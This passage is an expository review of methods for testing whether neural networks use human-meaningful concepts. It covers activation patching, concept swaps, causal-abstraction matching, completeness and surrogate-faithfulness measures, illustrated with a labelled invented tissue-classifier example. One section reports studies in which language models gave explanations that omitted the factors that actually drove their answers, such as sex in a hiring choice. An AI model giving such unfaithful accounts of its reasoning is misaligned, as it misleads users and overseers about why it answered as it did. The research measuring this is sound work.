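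Makelov and colleagues admit that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, because describing the same activations in rotated coordinates makes v the direction that carries the number. They argue that it is meaningful in real models, and give an example from GPT-2 Small, a language model. In one sentence, Mary and John visit a shop together, and the model should then complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". It uses information about which name came first to do so. The researchers searched one layer for a direction that would switch the positions of the names. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to the task.

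Patching along the identified direction closed 46.7% of the gap between the scores for the two names, but patching all of the layer's activations widened the gap by 8%. If the layer had carried the position of the names, patching all of it should have transferred that information too. Removing the part of the direction that later steps ignore should make little difference to a genuine direction, but it reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%.

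The researchers also found a direction that passed the test. It was in the model's residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Patching along it closed 140.7% of the gap, so on average the model then gave the wrong name a higher score than the right one. Patching still closed 127.5% of the gap when they removed the part of the direction that later steps ignore.

The risk is greatest when someone has chosen a direction because of its effect on the output, as in GPT-2 Small. A probe's vector could have the same fault, since nothing stops a probe from relying on activations that the rest of the network ignores. The pathologist can check her vector in three ways:

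- Patch the whole layer and see whether the score changes in the same direction.
- Remove the part of the vector that has no effect on later layers, and repeat the patch.
- Compare the patched activations with those of real slides, and look for values outside the usual range.

### Concept swaps in a deepfake detector

*Why Fake?* (Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret an intervention without such controls. The study examined a network that classifies pictures of faces as real or as deepfakes, which are faces that software has altered. An algorithm found 16 directions in one of the network's layers. The researchers named most of them, for instance "fake mouth" or "real nose", based on the parts of the face where each was active.

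They wrote the activations of each image as a base plus an amount uᵢ of each direction sᵢ:

z = base + u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + … + u₁₆s₁₆

They then combined the base of one image with the 16 amounts from another. In 87.34% of cases, the network's prediction for this mixture matched its prediction for the image that supplied the amounts. In a second test, they added or removed selected concepts in images the network had misclassified, which corrected 99.8% of the errors.

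Vanian and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the concepts drive the predictions. The 87.34% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network can make only two predictions. About 78% of the test images are fake, so if the researchers paired images at random and the network is usually right, roughly two-thirds of the pairs would have matched before any swap. The swap also changed all 16 directions at once, in a layer where about 25 directions account for more than 90% of the variation. It therefore transferred a large part of the activations regardless of what the directions mean, and cannot show that the network uses any particular concept.

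The corrections involve selected concepts, but the researchers chose directions the network was already sensitive to and pushed them towards the desired answer. They report no comparison with random directions. They did track the scores through successive edits on 20 images, and removing "fake" concepts and adding "real" ones shifted the scores as the names suggest.

Sensitivity alone is not enough to show that the network uses a concept. One direction in the study, which the researchers left unnamed, had a sensitivity score of 0.98 for "real", among the highest of the 16, but the concept was active in 0.0% of the images. The network would apparently respond to the concept if it occurred, as with the dormant activation in Makelov's example, but it is hard to see how the concept could explain any of the network's actual predictions.

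### Masking parts of retinal images

In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) intervened on the input instead. They divided each of 40 retinal photographs, ten from each of four datasets, into about seven regions. They then made 50 copies of each photograph with different combinations of regions blacked out.

The researchers tested two systems that report on lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye). One was MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and the other was a vision-language model, which answers questions about a picture. If a system's report on vessels depends on the vessels in the picture, its confidence should change more when the masks hide more of the relevant area. They measured this relationship as a correlation for each combination of system, concept and dataset.

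Of the 24 correlations, seven were significant at the 0.05 level under one method of weighting the copies, and eight under the other. Chance alone would produce about one. The vision-language model's correlations for vessels were significant in all four datasets, at about 0.6 to 0.7. Its correlations for lesions were lower and not significant. Several of MedSAM's were fairly high but not significant, such as 0.49 for the optic disc in one dataset (p = 0.053). With ten photographs per dataset, the nonsignificant results don't establish whether the relationship exists.

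The study also tested changes that an ophthalmologist would consider irrelevant, adding a date or the logo of Britain's National Health Service to the pictures. It measured the overlap between the explanations before and after, where 1 means identical. With MedSAM, the overlap after adding a logo was above 0.9 for the optic disc in three datasets and 0.45 in the fourth. For vessels, it was between 0.25 and 0.43.

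These experiments measure only the systems' reports about concepts, so they can show that a report of vessels depends on the wrong part of the image, but not whether a diagnostic model uses vessels to detect disease. Mollapour and colleagues say their results are not causal proof of such use, and that black patches may not correspond to any plausible change in a retina. A system might respond to the patch itself as well as to the loss of what it covers.

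### Fused glands and stain in the tissue classifier

The pathologist now applies erasure to her classifier. She takes new cancer slides that show both fused glands and a bluish stain, and erases one direction at a time. The results, which are invented like the rest of the example, are as follows:

| Direction erased | Mean malignancy score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | – |
| Fused glands | 0.62 | −0.18 |
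| Bluish stain | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Random | 0.79 | −0.01 |

Erasing the fused-glands concept lowers the score by much more than erasing a random direction, so the classifier uses that concept, as she predicted. She also predicted that the stain would not matter, but erasing it lowers the score by 0.10, so the classifier uses this artefact too.

She should check the control before relying on this. One random direction might have little effect by chance, so she needs many. The activations of real slides also tend to vary less along a random direction than along a concept's vector, so erasing the random direction tends to change them less. A fairer comparison would use random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the gland and stain vectors.

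She also needs to know whether the two results are separate. If the vector for fused glands contains some tint, part of the fall of 0.18 is due to the stain. She can test this by erasing that vector and checking whether a probe for the stain still works as well as before. Recolouring the slides is a better test of the stain's effect than erasure. If recolouring also lowers the mean score by about 0.10, she can be fairly confident that the effect is real and not caused by unnatural activations.

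A mean score does not show how many diagnoses would change. If the hospital treats scores above 0.5 as malignant, she should count the slides whose scores drop below that threshold when she removes the tint. Each of them is a cancer that the classifier might miss if the slide came from a laboratory that uses a different stain.

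## Checking whether the model combines concepts as people do

One of the pathologist's three predictions is that fused glands should count for less when there is change from earlier treatment. Because this prediction involves two concepts, changing one at a time, as she has done so far, cannot show whether it holds for the classifier.

She therefore compares the mean malignancy score for slides with each combination of the two concepts. These scores are invented too.

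| | No treatment change | Treatment change |
|---|---|---|
| Separate glands | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Fused glands | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Fused glands raise the classifier's score and treatment change lowers it slightly, both in the expected direction. But when both are present, the classifier gives a score of 0.75, while pathologists would expect about 0.30. At the hospital's threshold of 0.5, the classifier would report cancer in a typical treated patient with fused glands when a pathologist would not.

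### Changing two concepts together

Let s(g, t) be the mean score, where g is 1 for fused glands and t is 1 for treatment change. The interaction of the two concepts is the effect of fused glands on treated slides minus their effect on untreated slides:

interaction = [s(1, 1) − s(0, 1)] − [s(1, 0) − s(0, 0)]

The interaction is 0.70 − 0.70 = 0, so the classifier gives fused glands the same weight in every patient. If the score with both concepts present were 0.30, the interaction would be 0.25 − 0.70 = −0.45.

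The size of an interaction depends on the scale. A score cannot rise above 1, so a concept may add less to a slide that already scores high, even if the model just adds its concepts together before the last step. Odds avoid this problem. On untreated slides, fused glands raise the odds of cancer from 1:9 to 4:1, a factor of 36. On treated slides the factor is 57, while the pathologists' figure of 0.30 would give a factor of about 8. The classifier fails on both scales, but in a closer case the result could depend on the scale, so she should choose one before the test.

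Measuring an interaction also takes more data than measuring one concept's average effect. If the four groups are equally large and contain different patients, the interaction's standard error is twice as large, so she would need four times as many slides for the same precision. Treated patients with fused glands may also be rare. Editing each slide into all four versions would help, if she can do it without changing anything else.

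Each added yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations. Ten concepts have 1,024 combinations, too many to collect slides for, so the expert has to say which combinations matter.

### Case sets built from expert rules

An expert who can state her rules can turn them into test cases and check the model using only its answers. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), Steging, Renooij and Verheij did this for Dutch tort law, which determines when someone must pay for damage they caused. They wrote the law as five conditions on ten yes-or-no features. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of these features, 112 create a duty to pay.

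The researchers trained small neural networks on 500 cases, half of them with a duty to pay. The networks were 98 to 99% accurate on new cases drawn in the same way. The researchers then made a separate test set for each of two conditions. Every case in a set met all the other conditions, so the right answer depended only on the condition being tested.

One condition was imputability, meaning the act can be attributed to the person. In the 16 test cases where this was false, the networks should have output 0 but averaged 0.875. The reported accuracy on the full set, 91 to 94%, suggests that they got between half and three-quarters of the 16 wrong. For the other condition, unlawfulness, they averaged 0.018 when they should have output 0.

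Imputability may have been harder to learn because few cases depend on it alone. Only 16 of the 912 cases without a duty to pay fail on imputability alone, so a training set of 500 would contain about four of them, compared with about 15 that fail on unlawfulness alone. For the same reason, a network that ignored imputability completely would lose less than one percentage point on the ordinary test. Networks trained on 5,000 cases learned both conditions, but their training data covered all the possible cases, so a table of answers would have worked as well.

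Steging and his co-authors also repeated a 1993 experiment on an invented welfare benefit with six conditions. One condition combines two facts. Someone visiting an in-patient must live less than 50 miles from the hospital, and someone visiting an out-patient must live at least 50 miles away. In the ordinary data, ineligible people failed about four conditions on average, so a network could be right 98.95% of the time by checking only four of the six. The researchers also made a second kind of training data, in which every ineligible person failed exactly one condition. The table gives the accuracy of networks with one hidden layer, trained on 50,000 cases.

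| Training data | Ordinary cases | Near misses | Only age and sex decide | Only distance and patient type decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| Near misses | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The two kinds of training produced almost the same accuracy on ordinary cases, but the networks learned the rule about distance only from the near misses. When the researchers removed four of the six conditions, the networks learned the rule from ordinary data too, so it was not too hard for them. They presumably learned it then because they could no longer be accurate without it.

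The pathologist's archive may have the same weakness. If 2% of its slides show fused glands in treated patients without cancer, a classifier that ignores treatment can still be 98% accurate. She should collect such slides and test the classifier on them separately. She cannot generate them from a formula, as one can with legal cases, and her colleagues may disagree about the right answers.

A case set also covers only the situations that someone thought of. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a test of how a model extends what it knows to new problems. The researchers repeatedly train the model on small artificial datasets consistent with a theory and examine the functions it learns. Many functions fit a handful of points, so the ones the model tends to learn reveal its assumptions. If it has learned the theory, it should tend to learn functions that fit the theory. The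 model tested could predict planets' orbits but had not learned Newtonian mechanics. Good predictions of orbits are therefore weak evidence that a model calculates them as a physicist would.

### Inferring the model's rule from its answers

People can also try to infer the rule the model follows, instead of testing one they already have. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, start with two relations from logic. A concept is necessary for a class if the model never chooses the class without it, and sufficient if the model always chooses the class when the concept is present. For example, a doctor might ask whether a model ever diagnoses flu in a patient without a fever, and whether it diagnoses flu in every patient with one.

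To check whether a model combines concepts as people do, researchers train a second network to detect a concept from the model's activations. They run both networks on a varied set of unlabelled inputs and count the counterexamples to each relation being tested. These counts give a score from 0 to 1, where about 0.5 means no measurable relation.

This check was tried on a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs, each captioned with the correct word. The test pictures included all four combinations of animal and caption. The score for "a picture with the caption 'cat' is never classified as a dog" was 0.96. TCAV's directional derivatives were positive on every picture, which wrongly suggested that the word "cat" made "dog" more likely.

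To check combinations of concepts, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili fit a decision tree to the network's outputs. The tree tests one concept at a time, and each path through it describes a combination. If a classifier followed the pathologist's rule, its tree would test for fused glands and then, if they were present, for treatment. The tree for her actual classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, would need only the test for fused glands.

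Despite the paper's title, this method only measures which concepts and answers occur together, so correlated concepts can make its results misleading, as they can with a probe. The varied test pictures avoided this problem because animal and caption were not correlated in them.

### Matching a procedure to the activations

Even a complete set of test cases may not reveal how a model reaches its answers. Suppose someone sees a row of four shapes, each a circle or a square, and has to say whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. She could compare the first shape with the second and the third with the fourth, but comparing the first with the third and the second with the fourth gives the same answer for all 16 possible rows. Telling which comparisons a network makes requires looking at its intermediate steps.

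Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define what it means for a network to carry out a particular procedure. Both are causal models, meaning sets of variables in which some determine others. The procedure is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a step of the procedure has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. In symbols,

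τ(network after change i) = procedure after change ω(i)

where τ translates states of the network into states of the procedure, and ω translates the changes. This equation alone does not say where each step takes place, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, assigns each step its own separate part of the network.

In practice, researchers test a match by swapping values between inputs:

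1. Write the human procedure as a causal model with its intermediate steps.
2. Match each step to part of a layer's activations.
3. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Work out what the procedure would answer for the base if one step had the value it has for the source.
4. Run the network on the base, but replace the matching activations with those from the source.
5. Compare the two answers, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

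Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base-source pairs on which the network and the procedure agree after a swap. For example, the base might be the row circle, circle, circle, square. The first two shapes match and the last two do not, so the answer is no. In the source, the first two shapes differ. If the procedure replaces only the base's first result with this one, both pairs of shapes now count as different, and the answer becomes yes. The network agrees with the procedure here if its answer also changes to yes after the corresponding swap.

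The difficult part is finding the activations that match a step. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned this kind of task with many possible objects instead of two shapes. No set of individual activations matched the steps of the first procedure. But they found a match after rotating the activations of a layer, which means describing the same points with a different set of perpendicular axes. In this method, called distributed alignment search, a computer adjusts the rotation until the network's answers after a swap agree with the procedure's as often as possible.

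The pathologist can write a procedure with an intermediate step that records whether the evidence from the glands is absent, weak or strong. She doesn't need to look inside the present tissue classifier, because its answers already disagree with hers. Suppose the hospital obtains a new one that scores 0.30 when both concepts are present. If it combines the concepts as she does, copying the activations for "no treatment change" into a treated slide with fused glands should raise the score to about 0.80. The same swap on a treated slide with separate glands should change the score little.

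A match is rarely perfect, and it isn't always clear what an exception means. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows a simple procedure except on one input. A second procedure that includes the exception would match perfectly, so strictly speaking the network carries out the second one. But they think the simple procedure, with the exception treated as an error, may sometimes explain more. For a safety check, it matters which inputs are the exceptions. If the match is 95% and most of the failures involve treated patients, the network has probably missed the rule about treatment.

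### When almost any procedure fits

Distributed alignment search looks for the match that makes the network agree with the procedure, so a flexible enough search may succeed whatever the network does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen. They allow any reversible relabelling of the activations in each layer, instead of only rotations, and assume the following:

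- The possible inputs can be counted, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every possible output can be produced from some activations in each layer.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to hold the steps of the procedure.
- The network gives the correct answers.

Under these conditions, any procedure for the task matches any network that solves it. This is because a layer that keeps every input distinct has lost no information, so an unrestricted relabelling can work like an enormous lookup table, arranging the activations so that each swap lands on a point from which the network happens to give the required answer.

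Experiments have found such matches. Sutter and colleagues used the task from the previous section, in which a model completes a sentence with the right one of two names, as in "John gave a bottle of milk to". The procedure checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and then picks the name. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, the results of the swaps matched the procedure perfectly, even for models whose weights were still random. These models follow no procedure for the task, so the match must have come from the map.

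Geiger's definition partly allows for this objection, because it makes the claim relative to a chosen class of translations. Researchers usually allow only linear ones, such as rotations. One argument for this restriction is that later layers can easily use information in linear form. In Sutter's experiments, linear translations also followed the model's real abilities more closely. For the largest Pythia model, they came close to a perfect match only once it was fully trained.

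Restricting the search to linear steps could hide real ones, though. Geiger and colleagues know of no large pretrained language model in which a step has been shown to be non-linear, but they cite a small network that stores sequences in a clearly non-linear way. Sutter and colleagues find the evidence for non-linear concepts stronger. They call the problem a dilemma in their title because a linear search may miss a real procedure, while an unrestricted search can find procedures that are not there.

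Another reply is that a real match should hold for new inputs. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. A map they tested failed on sentences with names that were not in its training data, but flexible maps worked well on new sentences with familiar names. The test data therefore have to differ from the training data in more than wording. As with her probe, the pathologist should test the match on slides from other laboratories and check whether an untrained copy of the classifier matches her procedure equally well.

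### False matches with linear maps

Linear maps can produce false matches too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain how this happens when a layer has two unrelated directions. One separates the inputs by a property that the model may not use for the task. Moving the activations along the other changes the output. A linear map can join the two, so that swapping the property between inputs also changes the output as desired. The researchers call the result a parasite feature. The misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found are a special case, in which the model ignores the first direction completely.

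To show this, the researchers chose a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which male subjects take a singular verb and female subjects take a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Using a linear map, they found a feature in Pythia-1B that appeared to control the verb this way, so by the usual test the model seemed to follow the rule.

The second example tests a more plausible rule. At school, people learn to add two-digit numbers by adding the ones, carrying a one if the result is above nine, and then adding the tens. The language model Llama 3.1 8B answers more than 99% of such sums correctly. If it uses a carry, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 = 91 with the carry of zero from 18 + 11 = 29 should change its answer to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map could.

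The researchers then erased the two dimensions that the map had found. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while erasing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. If all digits are equally likely, 45% of these sums need a carry, so a model that had lost its only record of the carry would do much worse. The researchers acknowledge that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the test does not rule out that the model uses these dimensions. But the same kind of map could also make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than ten, which is not how people add.

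They also found a visible difference between real and parasite features when they moved activations to many points in the two dimensions and recorded how the output changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, all the original inputs lay in a region where the output did not change, and the direction that separated these inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

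A pathologist whose procedure matches a classifier can adapt the first experiment as a control. She can write an absurd procedure, such as one where fused glands count for less if the patient's file number is odd, and search for it in the classifier with the same method. If the absurd procedure matches as well as her own, her procedure's match is no evidence that the classifier reasons as she does.

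### The reasons that language models give

Much of this work would be unnecessary if the reasons that language models give for their answers were accurate. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the concepts a model mentions are the ones that affect its answers. In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of trials, and still did so in 70% after the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never sex.

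To measure this more generally, they had a second language model, GPT-4o, list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They defined the effect of concept C on the answer to question x as

effect(x, C) = average over new values c′ of D(answers to x with C = c′ ‖ answers to x)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions differ more. They also measured how often the model's explanations implied that the concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures across the concepts, so it is close to 1 when the model mentions influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely.

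The table gives the scores for 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, and newer models have since replaced all of them. The individual cases are more informative. One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, refused food and denied being underweight. Of the concepts in the question, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It always mentioned her blood pressure and pulse, which had an effect of only 0.07.

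Explanations can also score well despite an important omission. Another question described a rich man and a poor man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 for faithfulness, although only 2% of its explanations mentioned the men's wealth, which had a substantial effect (0.28) on its answers. An earlier study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024), found that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation, and concluded that people should not trust such explanations in general.

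Matton and colleagues note that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when it rewrote the questions, and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. They suggest changing several concepts together in future work, which would also be necessary to test how a model combines them. Suppose a language model reads pathology reports, and its explanation cites both the fused glands and the patient's earlier treatment. If both affect its answers, the explanation would score well on this measure, even if the model simply adds the two effects, as the tissue classifier does. To test whether it does, the pathologist would have to give it four versions of the same report, with and without fused glands and with and without earlier treatment, and check whether fused glands affect the answer less after treatment.

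## Finding what the chosen concepts leave out

The pathologist had put the bluish stain on her list, so she discovered that her classifier uses it. If she had left it off, her tests of fused glands would have given the same results. Two of the invented networks in the first section show why. One scores cancer as G × S, where G stands for fused glands and S for a second sign of disease. The other adds a term for the tint and computes G × S + 3T. Switching G from 0 to 1 raises both scores by S, so the size of the effects can't reveal the tint in any experiment that changes only the medical signs.

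### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who does not suspect it. They trained networks to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They planted each shortcut by altering the training images of one class. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag, "MGH", onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The other two shortcuts were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

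They then confirmed that each network had learned its shortcut. They added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured the share it now assigned to the altered class. They classified a network as relying on the shortcut if this share was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every shortcut.

When the researchers tested for the planted shortcut by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. They then simulated a user who had not thought of the shortcut by comparing the TCAV scores for the other concepts between a network with the shortcut and a normal one. They found no significant difference for any of the three shortcuts. This does not prove that the scores were the same, but the simulated user had an advantage over most real ones, because a hospital would seldom have a normal copy of its classifier. TCAV did avoid false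 alarms, whereas saliency maps often highlighted the tag even in networks that did not use it.

The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one of the two groups that the classifier might rely on shortcuts. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation shown | No warning, normal network | No warning, network with shortcut | Warning, normal network | Warning, network with shortcut |
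|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty network. The medians are rough, since people who had a warning but no explanation rated the faulty network above the normal one. Still, they are consistent with the other experiments in showing that TCAV helped people who already had a suspicion to test. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to compare explanation methods on unsuspected shortcuts and concluded, more hopefully, that some of the methods may be effective.

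### Measuring how much a list covers

Even if the pathologist cannot name what is missing from her list, she can estimate how much the list accounts for. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure for this because, as they point out, ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still be insufficient to explain a model's predictions. Completeness is the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that one can recover from a given set of concepts alone. As before, f computes a layer's activations and h turns them into an answer. The analyst proceeds as follows:

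1. For each image, multiply the activations by each concept's vector (a dot product) to get one score per concept. In networks that process an image in patches, do this for every patch.
2. Discard the activations and keep only the concept scores.
3. Train a small network, g, to turn the concept scores back into a full set of activations, from which the unchanged h can classify the images as accurately as possible.
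4. Measure the accuracy of this combination on new images and calculate

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tissue classifier has an accuracy of 0.92 and that half the slides show cancer, so guessing gives 0.50. The pathologist recovers an accuracy of 0.80 from fused glands and treatment change alone. The completeness of her two concepts is then (0.80 − 0.50)/(0.92 − 0.50), or about 0.71.

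The missing 0.29 may be partly due to the stain, but it isn't necessarily a flaw. Pathologists also look at dividing cells and dead tissue, which she left off her list to keep it short, and she would be glad if the classifier used them. A concept score also loses detail, since it may record that glands are fused but not how extensively. And g is a trained network, which may perform worse than the best possible one.

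To narrow this down, she can look at the slides that the full classifier gets right and the two concepts alone get wrong. There must be at least 12 of these in every 100 slides, because the accuracies differ by 0.12. If most of them are blue, or full of dividing cells, she has something specific to test next.

The size of the gap also doesn't reliably indicate how many concepts are missing. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model with several inputs, each 0 or 1 at random, that outputs 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. Completeness is 1 when every input is on the list, but leaving out a single input reduces it to 0, because that input reverses the output half the time. TCAV would also do badly, because raising one input raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the other half, so every TCAV score would be about 0.5.

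Yeh and colleagues adapt the Shapley value from game theory to divide credit among concepts that work together. They add the concepts in every possible order and average the rise in completeness from adding each one. If the model above has only two inputs, adding the first raises completeness by 0 and adding the second raises it by 1, so each input's average over the two orders is ½.

### Why high completeness can mislead

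Completeness measures whether the concepts contain enough information to give the right answers, not whether the model uses them. The first section described a network whose score for cancer is the tint. In that hospital's archive, the tint appears exactly when both medical signs do. The small network g can therefore calculate G × S from the two signs and give h the result in place of the tint. Then h classifies every slide correctly, so the completeness of the two signs is 1, although the original network uses neither.

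A theorem in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) makes the same limitation visible. It covers a single yes-or-no concept and a model that answers +1 or −1. The main term of the completeness score is then

½ + ½ × [p × |average answer with the concept| + (1 − p) × |average answer without it|]

where p is the share of inputs that show the concept. This is how often someone who knew only the concept could guess the model's answer correctly. Anyone could calculate it from a list of concepts and answers, without an intervention or a look inside the model.

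A list can also score well because its concepts are close to the answer. Yeh and colleagues applied their measure to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Four concepts found by their own search method reached a completeness of 0.97. Two were collections of mostly negative phrases, such as "poorly constructed", and the other two were mostly positive. Such phrases would be expected to predict whether a review is negative or positive. Similarly, the pathologist could raise the completeness of her list by adding "malignant-looking tissue", but she would learn little about what makes the tissue look malignant to the classifier.

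If the classifier owes part of its accuracy to a shortcut such as the stain, she should not want the medical concepts to reach a completeness of 1, because they should not account for that part. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022), a review of the field, notes that concepts from which researchers have removed accidental correlations can never be fully complete, because those correlations may carry further predictive information in the input.

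### Explanations that need a complicated stand-in

Another weakness of the network g is its power. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, call any procedure that turns an explanation back into the model's output a surrogate. They argue that researchers have reported high faithfulness for explanations that only a complicated surrogate could turn into the right answer. A user who sees five concepts with their importance scores cannot do that calculation in her head. In one of their tests, the surrogate used to measure completeness had about a million adjustable numbers and needed 205 million arithmetic operations per image.

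They propose a measure called SURF, for "surrogate faithfulness", whose stand-in needed 200 operations in the same test. If uₖ is the strength of concept k in an image and αₖ is the importance that the explanation gives it, the predicted score for a class is

α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₖuₖ

Nothing needs to be trained. SURF then compares these predictions with the model's actual output for every class, using two measures. The first is the average gap between the raw scores. The second, the probability error, is half the sum of the gaps between the probabilities. It is 0 when all the probabilities match and 1 when no class has a nonzero probability in both sets.

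To find out which measures to trust, Kumar and Ahuja applied them to explanations whose quality they knew in advance. They trained a ResNet-50 to sort photographs into 101 kinds of object and explained its last layer in three ways. The first explanation was the layer itself, with its own weights as the concepts. The second used the same concepts with random importances, and the third had random concepts and random importances.

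| Explanation | Same top class as the model, completeness stand-in | Same top class as the model, SURF | Probability error, SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's own weights | 9.0% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.86 |
| Random concepts and importances | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.88 |

The completeness stand-in agreed with the model far more often when the concepts were random than when they were perfect. It also gave the same result in the first two rows because it doesn't use the importances. SURF ranked the three explanations correctly, but its second row shows that an explanation can match the model's top class and still be poor, since the simple sum matched it 97.5% of the time and got the probabilities almost entirely wrong.

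Yeh and colleagues define completeness using the best possible g. The trained g behind the 9% must have been far from the best, because the layer's own weights contain all the information needed to reproduce its scores. The 9% therefore doesn't quite refute completeness as they define it. But an analyst only ever has a trained g, so the pathologist should repeat her calculation with two random directions in place of her concepts. If those gave an accuracy of 0.78, she could conclude little about fused glands or treatment from her 0.80.

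Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods that find concepts automatically, allowing each five concepts per class. On the object photographs, three methods matched the network's top class at least 99% of the time, but the lowest probability error was 0.195, and four methods had errors above 0.6. On a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the best method differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average. The researchers conclude that none of the seven is faithful.

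This conclusion applies to the last layer, where the network only computes a weighted sum. In earlier layers, a concept's effect can depend on which other concepts are present, so a simple sum would be the wrong comparison. For example, treatment change should alter the weight of fused glands. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that SURF does not work in those layers. They also suggest that some of the poor results occur because most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, and then fail on images of other classes. The concepts may still be real, but a user who adds them up will get a different answer from the network's.

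### Searching for unlisted concepts

Measuring completeness can suggest that something is missing, but finding it requires a search that does not start from the expert's list. Amirata Ghorbani, Kim and two colleagues introduced an early method for this, ACE, in 2019. Software cuts the images of one class into segments of several sizes and runs the segments through the network. It then groups segments with similar activations and calculates a TCAV score for each group. A person decides what each group shows, such as wheels or windows.

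ACE could easily miss the stain. If every cancer slide is bluish, every segment is too, so colour does not distinguish one group of segments from another. The method suits objects and parts that occupy a definite place in the picture, such as a hospital's tag.

Yeh and colleagues search directly for vectors that maximize completeness. They also require each vector to closely resemble the image patches that match it best, and to differ from the other vectors. They tested this on artificial images with up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which determined the right answers. Volunteers named the shape that the patches for each discovered concept had in common. The volunteers identified all five relevant shapes with this method, compared with an average of three with ACE. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the search found that the texture of grass, a concept people might not have listed,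 was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders for such searches. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large stock of directions, often thousands, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of only a few of them:

activations ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …, with most of the u's equal to 0

Ideally, each direction v will stand for one recognisable thing. In Kumar and Ahuja's comparison, a sparse autoencoder had the lowest probability error on the object photographs. But nobody can inspect thousands of directions as closely as the pathologist inspected the vector for fused glands, so some of the sorting has to be automatic.

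Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automate it with a second model. They observe that TCAV and probes leave unexamined whatever part of a model the expected concepts do not cover. SemanticLens starts instead from the model's components, such as its individual neurons:

1. For each neuron, find the images that activate it most strongly and crop them to the part responsible. About 30 images were enough in their tests on everyday photographs.
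2. Run the crops through CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one common space, and average the results. Each neuron now has a position in that space.
3. Write descriptions of valid concepts and of spurious ones, such as a scale bar in the photograph, and let CLIP place them in the same space.
4. Measure how close each neuron is to the descriptions, and how much it contributes to the model's predictions.

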